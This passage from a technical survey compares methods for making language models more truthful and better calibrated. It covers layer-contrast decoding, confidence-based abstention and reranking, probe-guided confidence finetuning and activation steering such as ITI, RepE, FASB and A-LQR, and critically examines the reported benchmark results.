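Beam search is the fairer baseline, since DESCAPE is itself a beam search. On TruthfulQA, DESCAPE scores 3.6 points higher than beam search for Llama and less than 1 point higher for the other two models. Llama's gain comes from more informative answers (78.2% against 71.3%), while its truthfulness fell slightly, from 63.6% to 62.0%.

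On Llama, DESCAPE reaches a FActScore of 67.2, 22 points above beam search, but on Mistral and Qwen it does slightly worse than beam search. In a trial on 100 biographies, the same decoder scored 57.8 with the penalty and bonus both set to zero and 61.6 with both switched on, which suggests that the confidence signal contributes only part of the gain on Llama. The rest of the difference from beam search would then have to come from other features of the decoder, such as how it removes duplicates and decides when to stop, or from the choice of biographies.

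For Llama, exact match on Natural Questions fell from 10.1% with greedy decoding to 1.8% with DESCAPE. On TriviaQA, DESCAPE beat greedy decoding but was 14 points below beam search. Ryu and colleagues attribute the weak exact-match results at least partly to longer answers, which can contain the right name without matching the reference exactly. Llama's answers to Natural Questions averaged 44 tokens with DESCAPE and 12 with greedy decoding. The bonus may have contributed to this increase. In ordinary beam search, every added token lowers an answer's total score. In DESCAPE, a token that earns the bonus raises the score if its probability is above 0.74, so the search can favour answers that keep adding predictable facts. This is at most part of the explanation, though, because Mistral's and Qwen's answers didn't get longer.

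Some of their evidence does support the explanation from length. When they told Llama to answer with only a name or short phrase, exact match rose by 13 points on Natural Questions and 6 on TriviaQA. They also used a looser measure, which counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference anywhere. By that measure, DESCAPE was ahead of beam search on TriviaQA for Llama (49.6% against 43.9%) and slightly behind on Natural Questions (75.8% against 77.3%). But an exact match always contains the reference, so the looser measure should never be lower than exact match. For beam search on TriviaQA it is 43.9%, while the exact match reported above is 53.6%, so the two measures must have used different questions, answers or references.

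Several other results cast doubt on how much the signal itself matters. The real and predicted signals put only 56% to 69% of candidates in the same zone, yet using the real one, which takes a second pass for every token, gave a lower True\*Info for all three models (46.7 against 48.5 for Llama). Ryu and colleagues also tried setting the thresholds from each model's own range of signals. For Llama, this moved the start of the penalty from 3 to 7.4, but True\*Info changed by only half a point. If spikes identified false words, such a large change in what counts as a spike should have made more difference. The 100-question trials are also noisy. Two runs of the same configuration scored 52.8 and 48.2 on TruthfulQA, a larger difference than DESCAPE's lead over beam search in the main results.

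DESCAPE is nearly as fast as greedy decoding, taking 27.5 milliseconds per token compared with 25.0, and faster than beam search, which takes 38.5. Much of that speed comes from a rule that stops the search once a finished answer scores better than every unfinished one. Without this rule, DESCAPE took 56.1 milliseconds per token in the TruthfulQA trial. Changing how a model picks its words also tends to correct some answers and make others wrong. On HotpotQA, where each question requires combining several facts, DESCAPE's overall accuracy was about the same as beam search's (35.7% against 34.7%), but it kept only 85% of the answers that beam search had got right.

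### Contrasting layers without training anything

Layer-contrast decoding needs neither labels nor a probe. Its best-known form is DoLa, short for "decoding by contrasting layers". DoLa applies the model's output layer to the activation from an earlier layer to get an early prediction of the next token. It then favours tokens with a high ratio of final to early probability. The idea is that factual knowledge enters the prediction in the later layers. If "Plymouth" goes from 0.40 in the early prediction to 0.50 in the final one, its ratio is 1.25. If "Provincetown" goes from 0.05 to 0.25, its ratio is 5, and DoLa picks it. On its own, this rule would also pick a nonsense word that rose from 0.0001 to 0.01, so DoLa considers only tokens with at least a set fraction of the top token's final probability. At every position, it chooses the early layer whose prediction differs most from the final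 one. *LayerCake* (2025) describes a related method, SLED, which adjusts the output by tracking how token scores change across layers. *PruneCD* (2025) replaces the early prediction with one from the same model with some of its layers removed.

DoLa and DESCAPE both compare a token's probability in the full model with its probability in a weaker version, but they use the ratio in nearly opposite ways. DoLa favours a token more the larger the ratio is, while DESCAPE penalises it once the ratio gets large. Both methods could be right, because DoLa's weaker version leaves out all the later layers and DESCAPE's only switches off some MLP blocks. Still, little is settled about what such a ratio means.

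*Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai, 2026) compared DoLa with ordinary decoding on multiple-choice questions. On TruthfulQA, DoLa raised the accuracy of the original LLaMA 7B from 25.3% to 34.6% and of LLaMA 65B from 30.8% to 33.3%. On FACTOR, where the model picks the true continuation of a text from four options, LLaMA 7B improved from 58.3% to 62.1% on Wikipedia articles, but LLaMA 65B fell from 72.1% to 70.4%. DoLa took 1.24 times as long as ordinary decoding. The choice of early layer matters a good deal. When Sakai and colleagues picked it by how narrowly the model's attention was focused, one of the TruthfulQA scores for LLaMA 7B rose from 30.5 to 36.5.

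In these tests, the model only ranks pre-written answers. When Ryu and colleagues had models write their own answers to TruthfulQA questions, DoLa lowered True\*Info from 44.4 to 39.3 for Llama 3.1 and from 39.7 to 34.3 for Qwen2.5. It raised the score only for Mistral, from 41.6 to 43.0. SLED raised the score by about 2 points for both Mistral and Qwen, but lowered it by about 2 points for Llama. Ryu and colleagues ran both methods with default settings, so tuning might have helped.

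Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Sharpness as Alerts*, tested more directly whether such adjustments help to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their training-free method, Activation Decoding, measures how strongly the activation of each word in the question points to a candidate token, and raises the token's probability if the support comes from a few words rather than evenly from all of them. They used the chat version of Llama 2 7B and short factual questions, with wrong answers taken either from the dataset or from the model's own output. Token probabilities alone gave an AUROC of 0.708 with the dataset's wrong answers and 0.721 with the model's own. Activation Decoding raised both scores by about 0.02, to 0.727 and 0.742, while DoLa's adjustment lowered the first to 0.690 and left the second almost unchanged at 0.723.

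## Withholding, reranking and restating answers by confidence

CoDec applies a confidence score to every token, but there are simpler ways to use one. A system can withhold answers with low scores, or sample several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Developers can also finetune the model to state the score. Guided decoding is only worth the extra computation if it works better than these methods.

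### When to answer

Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs $c$ points, and silence earns 0. In EURO's terms, $U_{ct}=1$ and $U_{ca}=c$, so it pays to give an answer if its probability $p$ of being right satisfies

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

If a wrong answer loses four points, the confidence threshold for answering is 0.8. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow, who in 1970 derived the best rule for balancing errors against refusals.

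Many benchmarks give no points for a wrong answer or for no answer. Then $c$ and the threshold are both 0, so a model should always guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this grading is one reason models keep making confident mistakes, and that the scoring of existing benchmarks should change.

The formula needs calibrated scores. When the forecasting model discussed earlier stated a confidence of about 0.93, it was right only 70% of the time. With $c = 4$, a user who trusts the 0.93 expects to gain 0.93 − 4 × 0.07 = 0.65 points per answer but loses half a point on average (0.70 − 4 × 0.30 = −0.50), so withholding the answers would have been better. The same mistake happens for any $c$ between about 2.3 and 13.3, the break-even values for answers that are right 70% and 93% of the time.

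Someone with labelled answers can avoid this problem by trying several cut-offs and keeping the one that earns the most.

### Coverage against accuracy

Coverage is the share of questions that a system answers. Raising the cut-off lowers coverage and, if the score ranks answers well, makes the remaining answers more accurate. For the ten invented answers used earlier to illustrate ECE:

| Cut-off | Coverage | Accuracy of answers given | Points with $c=4$ |
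|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20% | 100% | 2 |
| 0.8 | 40% | 75% | −1 |
| 0.6 | 60% | 83% | 1 |
| None | 100% | 60% | −10 |

The cut-off of 0.8 loses a point because the scores in the top bin are too high, though with so few answers this could easily be chance.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* measures this trade-off on 614 answers. At 70% coverage, accuracy was 92.6% with a probe that also used surface features such as length and token probabilities, and 88.4% with the surface features alone, so the probe reduced errors by about a third. At 95% coverage, the difference was within the noise. Another probe, which read the activations before the answer, did not measurably improve a baseline that included agreement among four samples, but its score is available earlier.

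A probe doesn't always beat signals that take less compute. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares a probe with the entropy of the answer's first token, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens. Both were used to identify questions for which none of six answers was correct. The probe's AUROC was higher by 0.15 for a Llama model and 0.11 for a Gemma model, but the two scores were nearly equal for a Qwen model (0.877 against 0.879).

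The model's own wording is a much worse guide to whether an answer is correct. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, and unhedged ones 40.2%. The degree of hedging separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.56.

### Withholding answers in a retrieval system

*Confidence-Based Response Abstinence* (Huang, Datla and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that helps customer-support agents at the bank Capital One. When an agent asks a question, a search component retrieves passages from about 8,500 internal documents, and Llama 3.1 8B writes an answer based on them. Researchers call this set-up retrieval-augmented generation. Experts have vetted the documents, so errors mostly arise when the search misses the right passage or the model misinterprets it. For example, a question about the payment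 deadline for one type of card may retrieve similar documents about several subtypes.

After the model writes an answer, the system runs the question, passages and answer through the model again and records the answer tokens' activations at one layer. An LSTM classifier, a small neural network that reads a sequence step by step, turns these activations into a confidence score. Experts supplied the labels by reviewing a sample of answers that agents had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. The training loss also penalises the gap between the classifier's average confidence in its verdicts and the share of those verdicts that are correct.

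This classifier reached an AUROC of 0.772, or 0.741 without the extra penalty. A score based on token probabilities reached 0.663, and a finetuned version of a hallucination detector from the company Vectara reached 0.634. Huang and colleagues say a simple feedforward network couldn't capture how the activations change over the answer, but they give no results for one or for a linear probe. It's therefore unclear how much the LSTM contributes.

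The next table shows what happens at different cut-offs. The last column applies the scoring rule above, with $c = 4$, to their rounded figures:

| Cut-off | Answers withheld | Accuracy of answers shown | Right answers still shown | Points per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 90% | 100% | 50 |
| 0.1 | 14.4% | 94% | 89% | 60 |
| 0.5 | 29.9% | 95% | 73% | 53 |
| 0.8 | 44.0% | 96% | 60% | 45 |
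| 0.9 | 52.0% | 97% | 52% | 41 |

The formula gives a cut-off of 0.8, but this earns less than showing every answer. The best cut-off in the table is 0.1. About two thirds of the answers that scored below 0.1 were right, so the scores are evidently much too low to serve as probabilities. Wrong answers may have been more common in the training sample than in the test data, which would push every score down. Platt scaling on a representative sample could correct most of this.

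Huang and colleagues highlight a cut-off of 0.5, which withholds about 30 of every 100 answers, including about 23 that were right. That is 15 or 16 more answers than a cut-off of 0.1 withholds, and roughly nine in ten of those extra answers were right. The higher cut-off is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does many times more harm than a right one does good, which they argue is the case in finance.

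The second pass through the model took 206 milliseconds on average. Reading layer 16 instead of layer 32 cut this to 127 milliseconds, because the upper half of the model doesn't have to run. Accuracy with layer 16 was 97% with a similar share of answers withheld (31.3%), so it was at least as good as layer 32 here too.

Luo, He and colleagues (2026) avoid the second pass in *You Only Pass Once*. They take the average activation for contexts that contain the answer, subtract the average for contexts that don't, and use the result as a fixed direction. The system abstains when the current activation scores low along this direction. On αNLI, a test of commonsense inference, they counted abstaining as correct when the context was insufficient. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 0.38 to about 0.75, within 0.02 of a two-pass version that uses twice as much compute. The method also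 edits the activations to improve the answers, so abstention may not account for the whole gain.

### Keeping the most confident of several answers

Withholding can remove wrong answers but can't replace them with right ones. Reranking sometimes can, if the model produces a right answer among several samples and the score picks it out. Liu and colleagues used this as a baseline for CoDec, under the name selective generation. They sampled four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest ActCab confidence. The table compares this with greedy decoding, using True\*Info for TruthfulQA and accuracy for the other sets:

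| Question set | Llama 2 7B: greedy | Reranked | Llama 2 13B: greedy | Reranked | Llama 3 8B: greedy | Reranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 32.80 | 24.91 | 39.00 | 30.12 | 38.35 | 32.27 |
| SciQ | 64.80 | 57.66 | 70.50 | 63.96 | 72.60 | 68.17 |
| TriviaQA | 68.90 | 56.43 | 76.75 | 62.43 | 73.70 | 61.08 |
| WikiQA | 23.05 | 11.16 | 30.04 | 17.36 | 25.93 | 19.42 |
| TruthfulQA | 27.50 | 30.62 | 28.62 | 30.71 | 25.03 | 30.79 |

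Reranking did worse than greedy decoding on all four datasets scored by accuracy, often by a wide margin. It did better on TruthfulQA, but for the two Llama 2 models the gain seems to come from refusals. With Llama 2 7B, truthfulness rose from 30.2% to 37.4% while informativeness fell from 91.0% to 81.9%. If only refusals are uninformative and they all count as truthful, the share of answers that were both true and informative fell from about 21% to 19%. For Llama 3 8B, the same calculation gives an improvement from 16% to 21%.

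These results are weak evidence against reranking, because all four candidates are random samples and the greedy answer isn't among them. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question a probability of 0.4 and each of twelve wrong answers 0.05. If each answer is a single token, greedy decoding always gets this question right. Four samples include the right answer with probability $1 - 0.6^4 = 0.87$, so even a perfect selector would do worse. On other questions, sampling finds right answers that greedy decoding misses, but Liu and colleagues note that greedy decoding is more stable.

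CoDec, by contrast, can fall back on the greedy answer in its final check, so a fairer baseline would include that answer as a fifth candidate. Readers would also need the accuracy of one randomly chosen sample to tell whether ActCab's choices were better than chance. CoDec processes seven candidates at every token and also needs a greedy answer, so a reranker using similar computation could choose from about eight complete answers instead of four.

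A more careful test still found little benefit from reranking. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, studied two models that reason before answering, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. They trained a linear probe on answers to 10,000 TriviaQA questions. It reads the last token before the final answer, after the model has finished reasoning. They then sampled 32 answers per question and compared the highest-scoring answer with a majority vote. The last column shows how often at least one of the 32 was right, which is the most that any selector could achieve:

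| Model | Question set | One sample, on average | Highest probe score | Majority vote | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | TriviaQA | 72.9 | 77.8 | 77.1 | 87.9 |
| | EntityQuestions | 26.7 | 31.5 | 30.6 | 44.7 |
| | Natural Questions | 44.0 | 45.8 | 49.2 | 69.5 |
| | SimpleQA | 6.6 | 7.4 | 7.7 | 24.6 |
| Ministral-3-8B | TriviaQA | 66.4 | 71.7 | 72.8 | 84.4 |
| | EntityQuestions | 20.7 | 23.1 | 23.7 | 36.3 |
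| | Natural Questions | 37.0 | 40.6 | 40.5 | 63.1 |
| | SimpleQA | 6.1 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 26.2 |

The single-sample figures come from a separate run with ten samples per question. The probe chooses better than chance, but majority voting does about as well without labels or access to activations. Both miss most of the possible improvement.

The probe is much better at recognizing questions the model can answer than at choosing between answers to one question. For Qwen on TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.948 across all answers, but 0.743 when Xi and colleagues compared right and wrong answers to the same question. This within-question AUROC, which is the relevant measure for CoDec, was 0.650 for Qwen and 0.637 for Ministral over all four datasets. Counting how many samples gave the same answer had AUROCs of 0.637 and 0.669.

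A question-level score is still useful for deciding how many samples to draw. If each sample is right with probability $\mu$, at least one of $k$ independent samples is right with probability $1-(1-\mu)^k$. Yang and colleagues used their pre-answer probes to predict this probability on competition mathematics. For Qwen3-8B and 16 samples, the mean squared error was 0.027. Predicting from whether one sampled answer was actually right gave a larger error of 0.125, because a single success or failure is weak evidence of how likely another sample is to be right.

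### Teaching a model to state the probe's score

Someone who uses a model through a text interface can't run a probe on its activations. Xi and colleagues therefore used their probe as a teacher, so that the finetuned model states a similar confidence in words. They call the method probe-guided self-distillation, or Probe-SD:

1. The reasoning model answers each of 15,000 TriviaQA training questions 20 times, with its reasoning and a stated confidence from 1 to 100.
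2. The probe scores every answer.
3. A program replaces the stated confidence with the probe's score, both at the end and wherever the reasoning mentions a confidence.
4. A second model, Gemma 4 31B, checks that the wording fits the new number. The procedure keeps at most one answer per question, preferring those whose score is close to the question's average.
5. Xi and colleagues finetune the base version of the same model on 10,000 of these texts.

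In one example, Qwen wrongly named York as the first British city to be a European City of Culture, with a confidence of 85. The program changed the confidence to 66 and left the wrong answer unchanged, so the finetuning is meant to change the stated confidence without correcting any facts. A variant, Probe-SD-Q, gives each text the average probe score over all 20 answers to the question, because the probe is more reliable at the question level.

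The results for Qwen3-14B compare TriviaQA with the average over the other three sets, which played no part in training:

| Source of confidence | TriviaQA: ECE | TriviaQA: AUROC | Other sets: ECE | Other sets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, stated | 0.178 | 0.825 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| The same after isotonic regression | 0.013 | 0.825 | 0.274 | 0.714 |
| Finetuned on the share of right samples | 0.093 | 0.878 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
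| ConfTuner | 0.048 | 0.913 | 0.125 | 0.815 |
| Probe-SD | 0.024 | 0.928 | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| Probe-SD-Q | 0.012 | 0.930 | 0.099 | 0.785 |
| The probe itself | 0.014 | 0.948 | 0.062 | 0.795 |

Isotonic regression works on TriviaQA, where Xi and colleagues fitted it, but much less well on other datasets. Probe-SD transfers better and also improves the ranking. Most of the improvement comes from the new numbers, since the same finetuning without them left the ECE on the other datasets at 0.522. For Ministral, Probe-SD-Q lowered the ECE on those datasets from 0.634 to 0.089.

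ConfTuner, an earlier method that trains only the final confidence, ranks answers on the other sets better than Probe-SD does. But its final confidence often contradicts the model's reasoning. When the reasoning also stated a confidence, the two differed by more than 20 points in 28.0% of cases, compared with 0.1% for Probe-SD.

Surprisingly, the share of correct samples makes a worse training label than the probe's score, even though it estimates the model's accuracy on the training questions more closely. Xi and colleagues suggest that the probe's scores are easier to learn because they depend only on information in the model's activations. The other labels also vary for reasons that the activations don't reflect, so the finetuned model has to memorize them question by question. Consistent with this, models finetuned on the probe's ranking reproduced their training labels more closely.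 Nearly all of that ranking's advantage on the other sets came from questions that the model almost never answered correctly.

The stated confidence is still unreliable where accuracy is very low. On SimpleQA, the model finetuned with Probe-SD-Q was right 7.7% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.101. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.077 would have produced a better score of 0.071. The method also can't fix errors the probe misses. An operator with access to the activations has little reason to finetune, since the probe is better calibrated on new question sets and takes far less compute to train.

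Stated confidence can also be used to weight sampled answers in a vote. With 16 samples per TriviaQA question from the finetuned Qwen model, confidence-weighted voting was right 79.1% of the time, majority voting 78.6%, and the single most confident answer 77.8%. The lead over majority voting could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.1 to 1.0 points.

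## Editing the activations instead

Activation editing adds a vector to some of the model's activations, which changes the input to later layers. This can make a very unlikely word the most probable one, whereas a confidence score can only choose among likely candidates. Researchers find the vector's direction with labelled examples, often by training the same kind of linear probe that others use to score confidence.

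### ITI: shifting selected attention heads

LLaMA 7B, the main model in *Inference-Time Intervention*, has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each. Li and colleagues turned TruthfulQA into 5,918 question-answer pairs, with answers that were either true or false, ran each pair through the model and recorded every head's output at the last token. They trained one linear probe per head on four fifths of the pairs and measured its accuracy on the rest. Many probes did no better than chance, while the best, trained on a head in layer 14, reached about 83%. They split the pairs at random, so answers to the same question could appear in both parts, which probably raised the measured accuracy a little.

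ITI edits only the $K$ heads with the most accurate probes. If $x_l$ is the activation that enters layer $l$, the attention part of the layer becomes

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \sum_{h} Q_l^h\Big(\text{Att}_l^h(P_l^h x_l) + \alpha\, s_l^h\, \theta_l^h\Big).$$

Here $P$ maps the activation into the head's smaller space, Att brings in information from earlier tokens, and $Q$ maps the result back. ITI adds the last term. The vector $\theta$ is the head's truthful direction, $s$ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along it, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the shift, so $\alpha = 5$ shifts each selected head's output by five standard deviations. The vector $\theta$ is zero for all other heads.

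ITI adds one constant vector per layer, whatever the question or token, which explains why it ran almost as fast as greedy decoding in Liu and colleagues' speed test. But it also shifts the activations just as much when the model was already about to answer correctly.

Two obvious choices for $\theta$ are the probe's weights and the difference between the head's average output for true answers and its average output for false ones. If $\theta$ is the weights, the gradient of $\log p$ is $(1-p)\,\theta$, so moving the head's output along $\theta$ raises the probe's output $p$ fastest. This makes the probe more confident, but whether the answer also becomes truer depends on whether the model itself uses that direction. If the probe has learned a surface feature of true answers, such as cautious wording, the edit may only make the wording more cautious.

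Li and colleagues had no theory for choosing $K$ and $\alpha$, so they tried a range of values. A higher $\alpha$ made answers more truthful but less helpful. Their best-known result is for Alpaca, a version of LLaMA 7B finetuned to follow instructions, whose share of truthful answers rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. That figure doesn't measure how informative the answers were, and the gains on three other benchmarks were smaller. Still, in 2023 the Alpaca result was good evidence that a direction found by a probe can influence what a model writes.

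### RepE: a direction for every layer

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan et al., 2023) proposed a related method that works with whole layers instead of selected heads. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) divides representation engineering into a reading step, which finds the direction for a concept, and a control step, which uses that direction to change the output.

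To find the direction, researchers run pairs of prompts that differ in one respect. One prompt might tell the model to answer honestly and the other to answer dishonestly, or both might contain the same question, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. At each layer, subtracting one activation from the other gives a difference $d_i$ for each pair. Principal component analysis then finds the direction along which these differences are largest:

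$$v = \arg\max_{\|v\|=1} \sum_i (v\cdot d_i)^2.$$

Squaring removes the sign, so RepE needs labelled examples to determine which end of $v$ corresponds to "true". During generation, it replaces the activation $h$ at each chosen layer with $h + \alpha v$.

This procedure needs well-matched pairs. Suppose the true answer always scores 1 higher on a "truth" axis, but is also 3 units longer in half of the pairs and 3 units shorter in the other half. The length differences cancel in the average, leaving only the truth difference. Principal component analysis would pick length instead, because the squared difference is 9 for length and only 1 for truth. But averaging doesn't help if every pair differs in the same unwanted way. That was a risk in Liu and colleagues' comparison, because its right and wrong answers came from different sources.

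### Why one strength doesn't suit every question

An example with invented numbers shows how a fixed shift can correct one answer and make another wrong. Suppose an activation has two numbers and the truthful direction is $v = (0.8, 0.6)$. The model's output layer computes each word's score as a weighted sum of the two numbers. The right word's lead over the highest-scoring wrong word is then also a weighted sum, and its weights differ between questions because the candidate words differ. If the lead is negative, greedy decoding picks the wrong word.

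| Question | Activation | Weights for the lead | Lead, unedited | Lead after adding $2v$ | Lead after adding $4v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−1.0, −0.4) | (1, 1) | −1.4 | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| B | (1.0, 0.2) | (1, −2) | 0.6 | −0.2 | −1.0 |
| C | (−2.0, −2.2) | (0.5, 0.5) | −2.1 | −0.7 | 0.7 |

Adding $2v$ corrects the answer to A, makes the answer to B wrong and leaves the answer to C wrong. A needs a strength above 1 and C needs one above 3, but B stays correct only below 1.5, so no single strength gets all three right. B becomes wrong because the shift raises the rival word's score more than the right word's. A direction estimated from many questions will favour the right word on average, but not for every question.

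However, the unedited activations have projections on $v$ of −1.04 for A, 0.92 for B and −2.92 for C. A method that computed these projections before editing could leave B unchanged and shift C more than A.

### LITO: trying several strengths

*Enhanced Language Model Truthfulness with Learnable Intervention and Uncertainty Expression* (Fatahi Bayat, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found this pattern in Llama 2 Chat 7B. Different questions from Natural Questions needed different ITI strengths, and some, such as "What flag is red and has a gold star?", got a wrong answer at every strength tested. All three CoDec authors also worked on this paper.

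Their method, LITO, generates an answer at each of five strengths (5, 10, 15, 20 and 25) and averages the last-layer activations over each answer's tokens. An LSTM takes the five averages in order of strength and estimates how likely each answer is to be right. LITO returns the answer with the highest average token probability among those that score above 0.5. If none scores above 0.5, it replies "I have no comment".

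They scored each method by the geometric mean of its accuracy and its truthfulness, where a truthful answer is either right or a refusal. The table gives this score for Llama 2 Chat 7B. The ITI column uses whichever of the five strengths did best on each set, and the cut-off column takes the most probable of the five answers but declines if its average token probability is 0.6 or less:

| Question set | Unedited | ITI, best strength | Cut-off on token probability | LITO |
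|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 29.2 | 31.7 | 33.5 | 38.8 |
| SciQ | 65.4 | 66.1 | 65.8 | 66.2 |
| TriviaQA | 70.0 | 70.7 | 72.3 | 74.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 45.1 | 49.9 | 49.4 | 49.6 |

LITO gains most on Natural Questions, but much of that gain may come from refusing to answer. If the unedited model never declines, its accuracy there is 29.2%. Its score would rise to 38.8 if it kept the same right answers but turned about 22 wrong answers in every 100 into refusals. The simple cut-off needs no training and achieves nearly half of LITO's gain on Natural Questions and more than half on TriviaQA. For Vicuna 7B, another chat model, the cut-off did slightly better than LITO on SciQ and TriviaQA. LITO also has to generate five complete answers, so it lacks the speed that makes ITI attractive.

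### FASB: stepping back when a probe detects a problem

Cheng, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Steering When Necessary*, used probes to decide when to edit. Their method, FASB, selects 24 attention heads in the same way as ITI and then works as follows:

1. After every token, the probes on the selected heads each estimate the probability that the answer so far is true. FASB averages these estimates and subtracts the average from 1 to get a deviation probability $p$.
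2. If $p$ is below a threshold of 0.4 to 0.5, generation continues without any edit.
3. If $p$ is above the threshold, FASB deletes the last ten tokens.
4. The model writes on from there, and FASB adds $\alpha\,p\,\theta$ to each selected head, so a larger deviation leads to a stronger push.

The deletion matters because earlier words often lead to a false one. In the Einstein example, a probe may detect the error only at "math", but by then the model has already written that he flunked something. If the edit starts at that point, there are few true ways to continue the sentence.

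Cheng and colleagues tested FASB on TruthfulQA with Llama 2 7B Chat. They also tried a variant that uses the difference between average activations as the direction and detects deviations by comparing each activation with the two averages:

| Method | Truthful | Informative | True\*Info |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 66.83 | 99.51 | 66.50 |
| ITI | 94.49 | 80.55 | 76.11 |
| FASB with probes | 93.88 | 85.81 | 80.56 |
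| FASB with averages | 88.37 | 94.98 | 83.94 |

Refusals can't explain these gains. The share of answers that are both truthful and informative is at least the sum of the two percentages minus 100. That minimum is 79.7% for FASB with probes, 83.4% for FASB with averages, and 75.0% for ITI, all above the unedited model's maximum of 66.8%. Two finetuned language models judged the answers, so the comparison depends on how accurately they grade.

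The experiments with parts of the method removed are more surprising. MC1 is the share of multiple-choice questions on which the model gives the true answer the highest probability:

| Version | True\*Info | MC1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full method, with probes | 80.56 | 48.71 |
| Same trigger, but fixed strength | 82.08 | 42.96 |
| Fixed strength for every answer, no trigger | 76.11 | 38.31 |
| Decision based on the question alone | 72.55 | 41.86 |
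| No stepping back | 62.11 | 35.01 |
| Unedited | 66.50 | 33.41 |

True\*Info falls to 62.11 without stepping back, which is worse than not editing, so detecting an error and changing the activations from that point on isn't enough. Fixed strength does better than adaptive strength when the model writes its own answers (82.08 against 80.56). Only the multiple-choice scores support Cheng and colleagues' claim that the comparison favors adaptive strength. Most of the benefit for written answers seems to come from choosing when to edit and from removing the faulty words.

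Probing only the question works less well, which fits the earlier finding that question-level scores mostly reflect difficulty. On TruthfulQA, the probes gave nearly all questions truthfulness scores between 0.3 and 0.5, a range too narrow for deciding which answers to edit.

Results changed little for thresholds between 0.3 and 0.5, but True\*Info dropped sharply at 0.6. Cheng and colleagues suggest that excessive intervention may be the cause. But a higher threshold triggers fewer edits, so it seems more likely that FASB was missing errors.

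FASB combines confidence reading with editing, but its probes can't check whether an edit worked. When the direction is the probe's own weight vector, adding $r\theta$ to an activation $x$ changes the probe's raw score to

$$\theta\cdot(x + r\theta) = \theta\cdot x + r\,\|\theta\|^2.$$

The score rises after every edit, whether or not the new text is true. Checking the result would require either a separate probe, preferably one that reads activations the edit doesn't directly change, or a second pass over the finished text with the edit turned off.

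The probes and directions from TruthfulQA transferred to other questions. A score for the probability placed on true answers rose from 49.5 to 59.3 on a multiple-choice version of Natural Questions and from 61.2 to 67.6 on one of TriviaQA. ITI also achieved most of that improvement, reaching 56.5 and 66.5. These tests don't measure whether the model would be correct more often when writing its own answers.

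### Steering towards a target value

Several methods from 2026 replace the constant push with a target. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, measure how far an activation $z_k$ at layer $k$ already points in the truthful direction $v_k$ and compare this with a target $\beta_k^*$. The smallest shift that reaches the target is

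$$(\beta_k^* - v_k\cdot z_k)\,v_k.$$

With a target of 1, the three questions in the example above would get shifts of 2.04, 0.08 and 3.92. The leads would become 1.46, 0.57 and 0.64, so all three answers would be right. The rule also pushes back an activation that is already beyond the target.

A shift in one layer carries over into the next, so separate corrections at every layer can add up to too much. Skifstad and colleagues' method, A-LQR, plans for this with a standard tool from control engineering, the linear quadratic regulator. The regulator chooses the shifts $u_k$ that minimize

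$$\sum_k \left(\delta_k^\top Q_k\,\delta_k + u_k^\top R_k\,u_k\right),$$

where $\delta_k$ is the remaining distance from the target activation and the matrices $Q_k$ and $R_k$ set how heavily to penalize errors and large edits. This calculation requires a linear model of each layer. Skifstad and colleagues approximate every layer by a matrix of its local slopes, the Jacobian, and compute a correction matrix $K_k$ for each layer once, in advance. During generation, A-LQR only has to measure the current activation and add

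$$u_k = (\beta_k^* - v_k\cdot z_k)\,K_k v_k.$$

Reusing the same matrices is reasonable only if a layer's slopes are similar for different inputs. For Gemma 2 2B, a similarity score that runs from 0 to 1 reached about 0.8 in the early and late layers but only around 0.5 in between, even for related prompts. The approximation is therefore weakest in the middle layers, where probes usually detect the clearest signal about truth.

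Skifstad and colleagues tested A-LQR on TruthfulQA. They also ran MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, which they didn't use to choose the settings:

| Model | True\*Info, unedited | True\*Info, A-LQR | MMLU, unedited | MMLU, A-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.6 | 67.8 | 51.9 | 48.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 46.2 | 63.6 | 64.7 | 65.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 53.2 | 76.3 | 78.8 | 71.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 55.3 | 84.7 | 82.8 | 75.4 |

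The gains are large, and at least 92% of the answers stayed informative. But both Qwen models lost about seven points on MMLU, so the edit that helped them avoid myths also made them worse at recalling ordinary facts. On Qwen2.5 14B, another recent method, ODESteer, reached a True\*Info of 71.6 and lost less than one point on MMLU, which many users would prefer. ITI did poorly in the same tests, raising True\*Info by 7 points for Llama 3 8B and 4 for Qwen2.5 14B but slightly lowering it for Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 32B.

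### Editing whole sentences of reasoning

In *Search for Truth from Reasoning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied activation editing to models that reason at length before answering. To label a sentence of reasoning, they had the model continue from it several times. They labeled the sentence true if every continuation reached the right answer and false if none did, and discarded sentences with mixed results.

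Linear probes on attention heads predicted success with only about 55% accuracy from the activation at an arbitrary token. Accuracy rose to more than 69% at the ends of sentences, and to about 78% after grouping the sentences into clusters and training a separate probe for each. This is another reason to doubt that a probe can judge single tokens, as CoDec requires.

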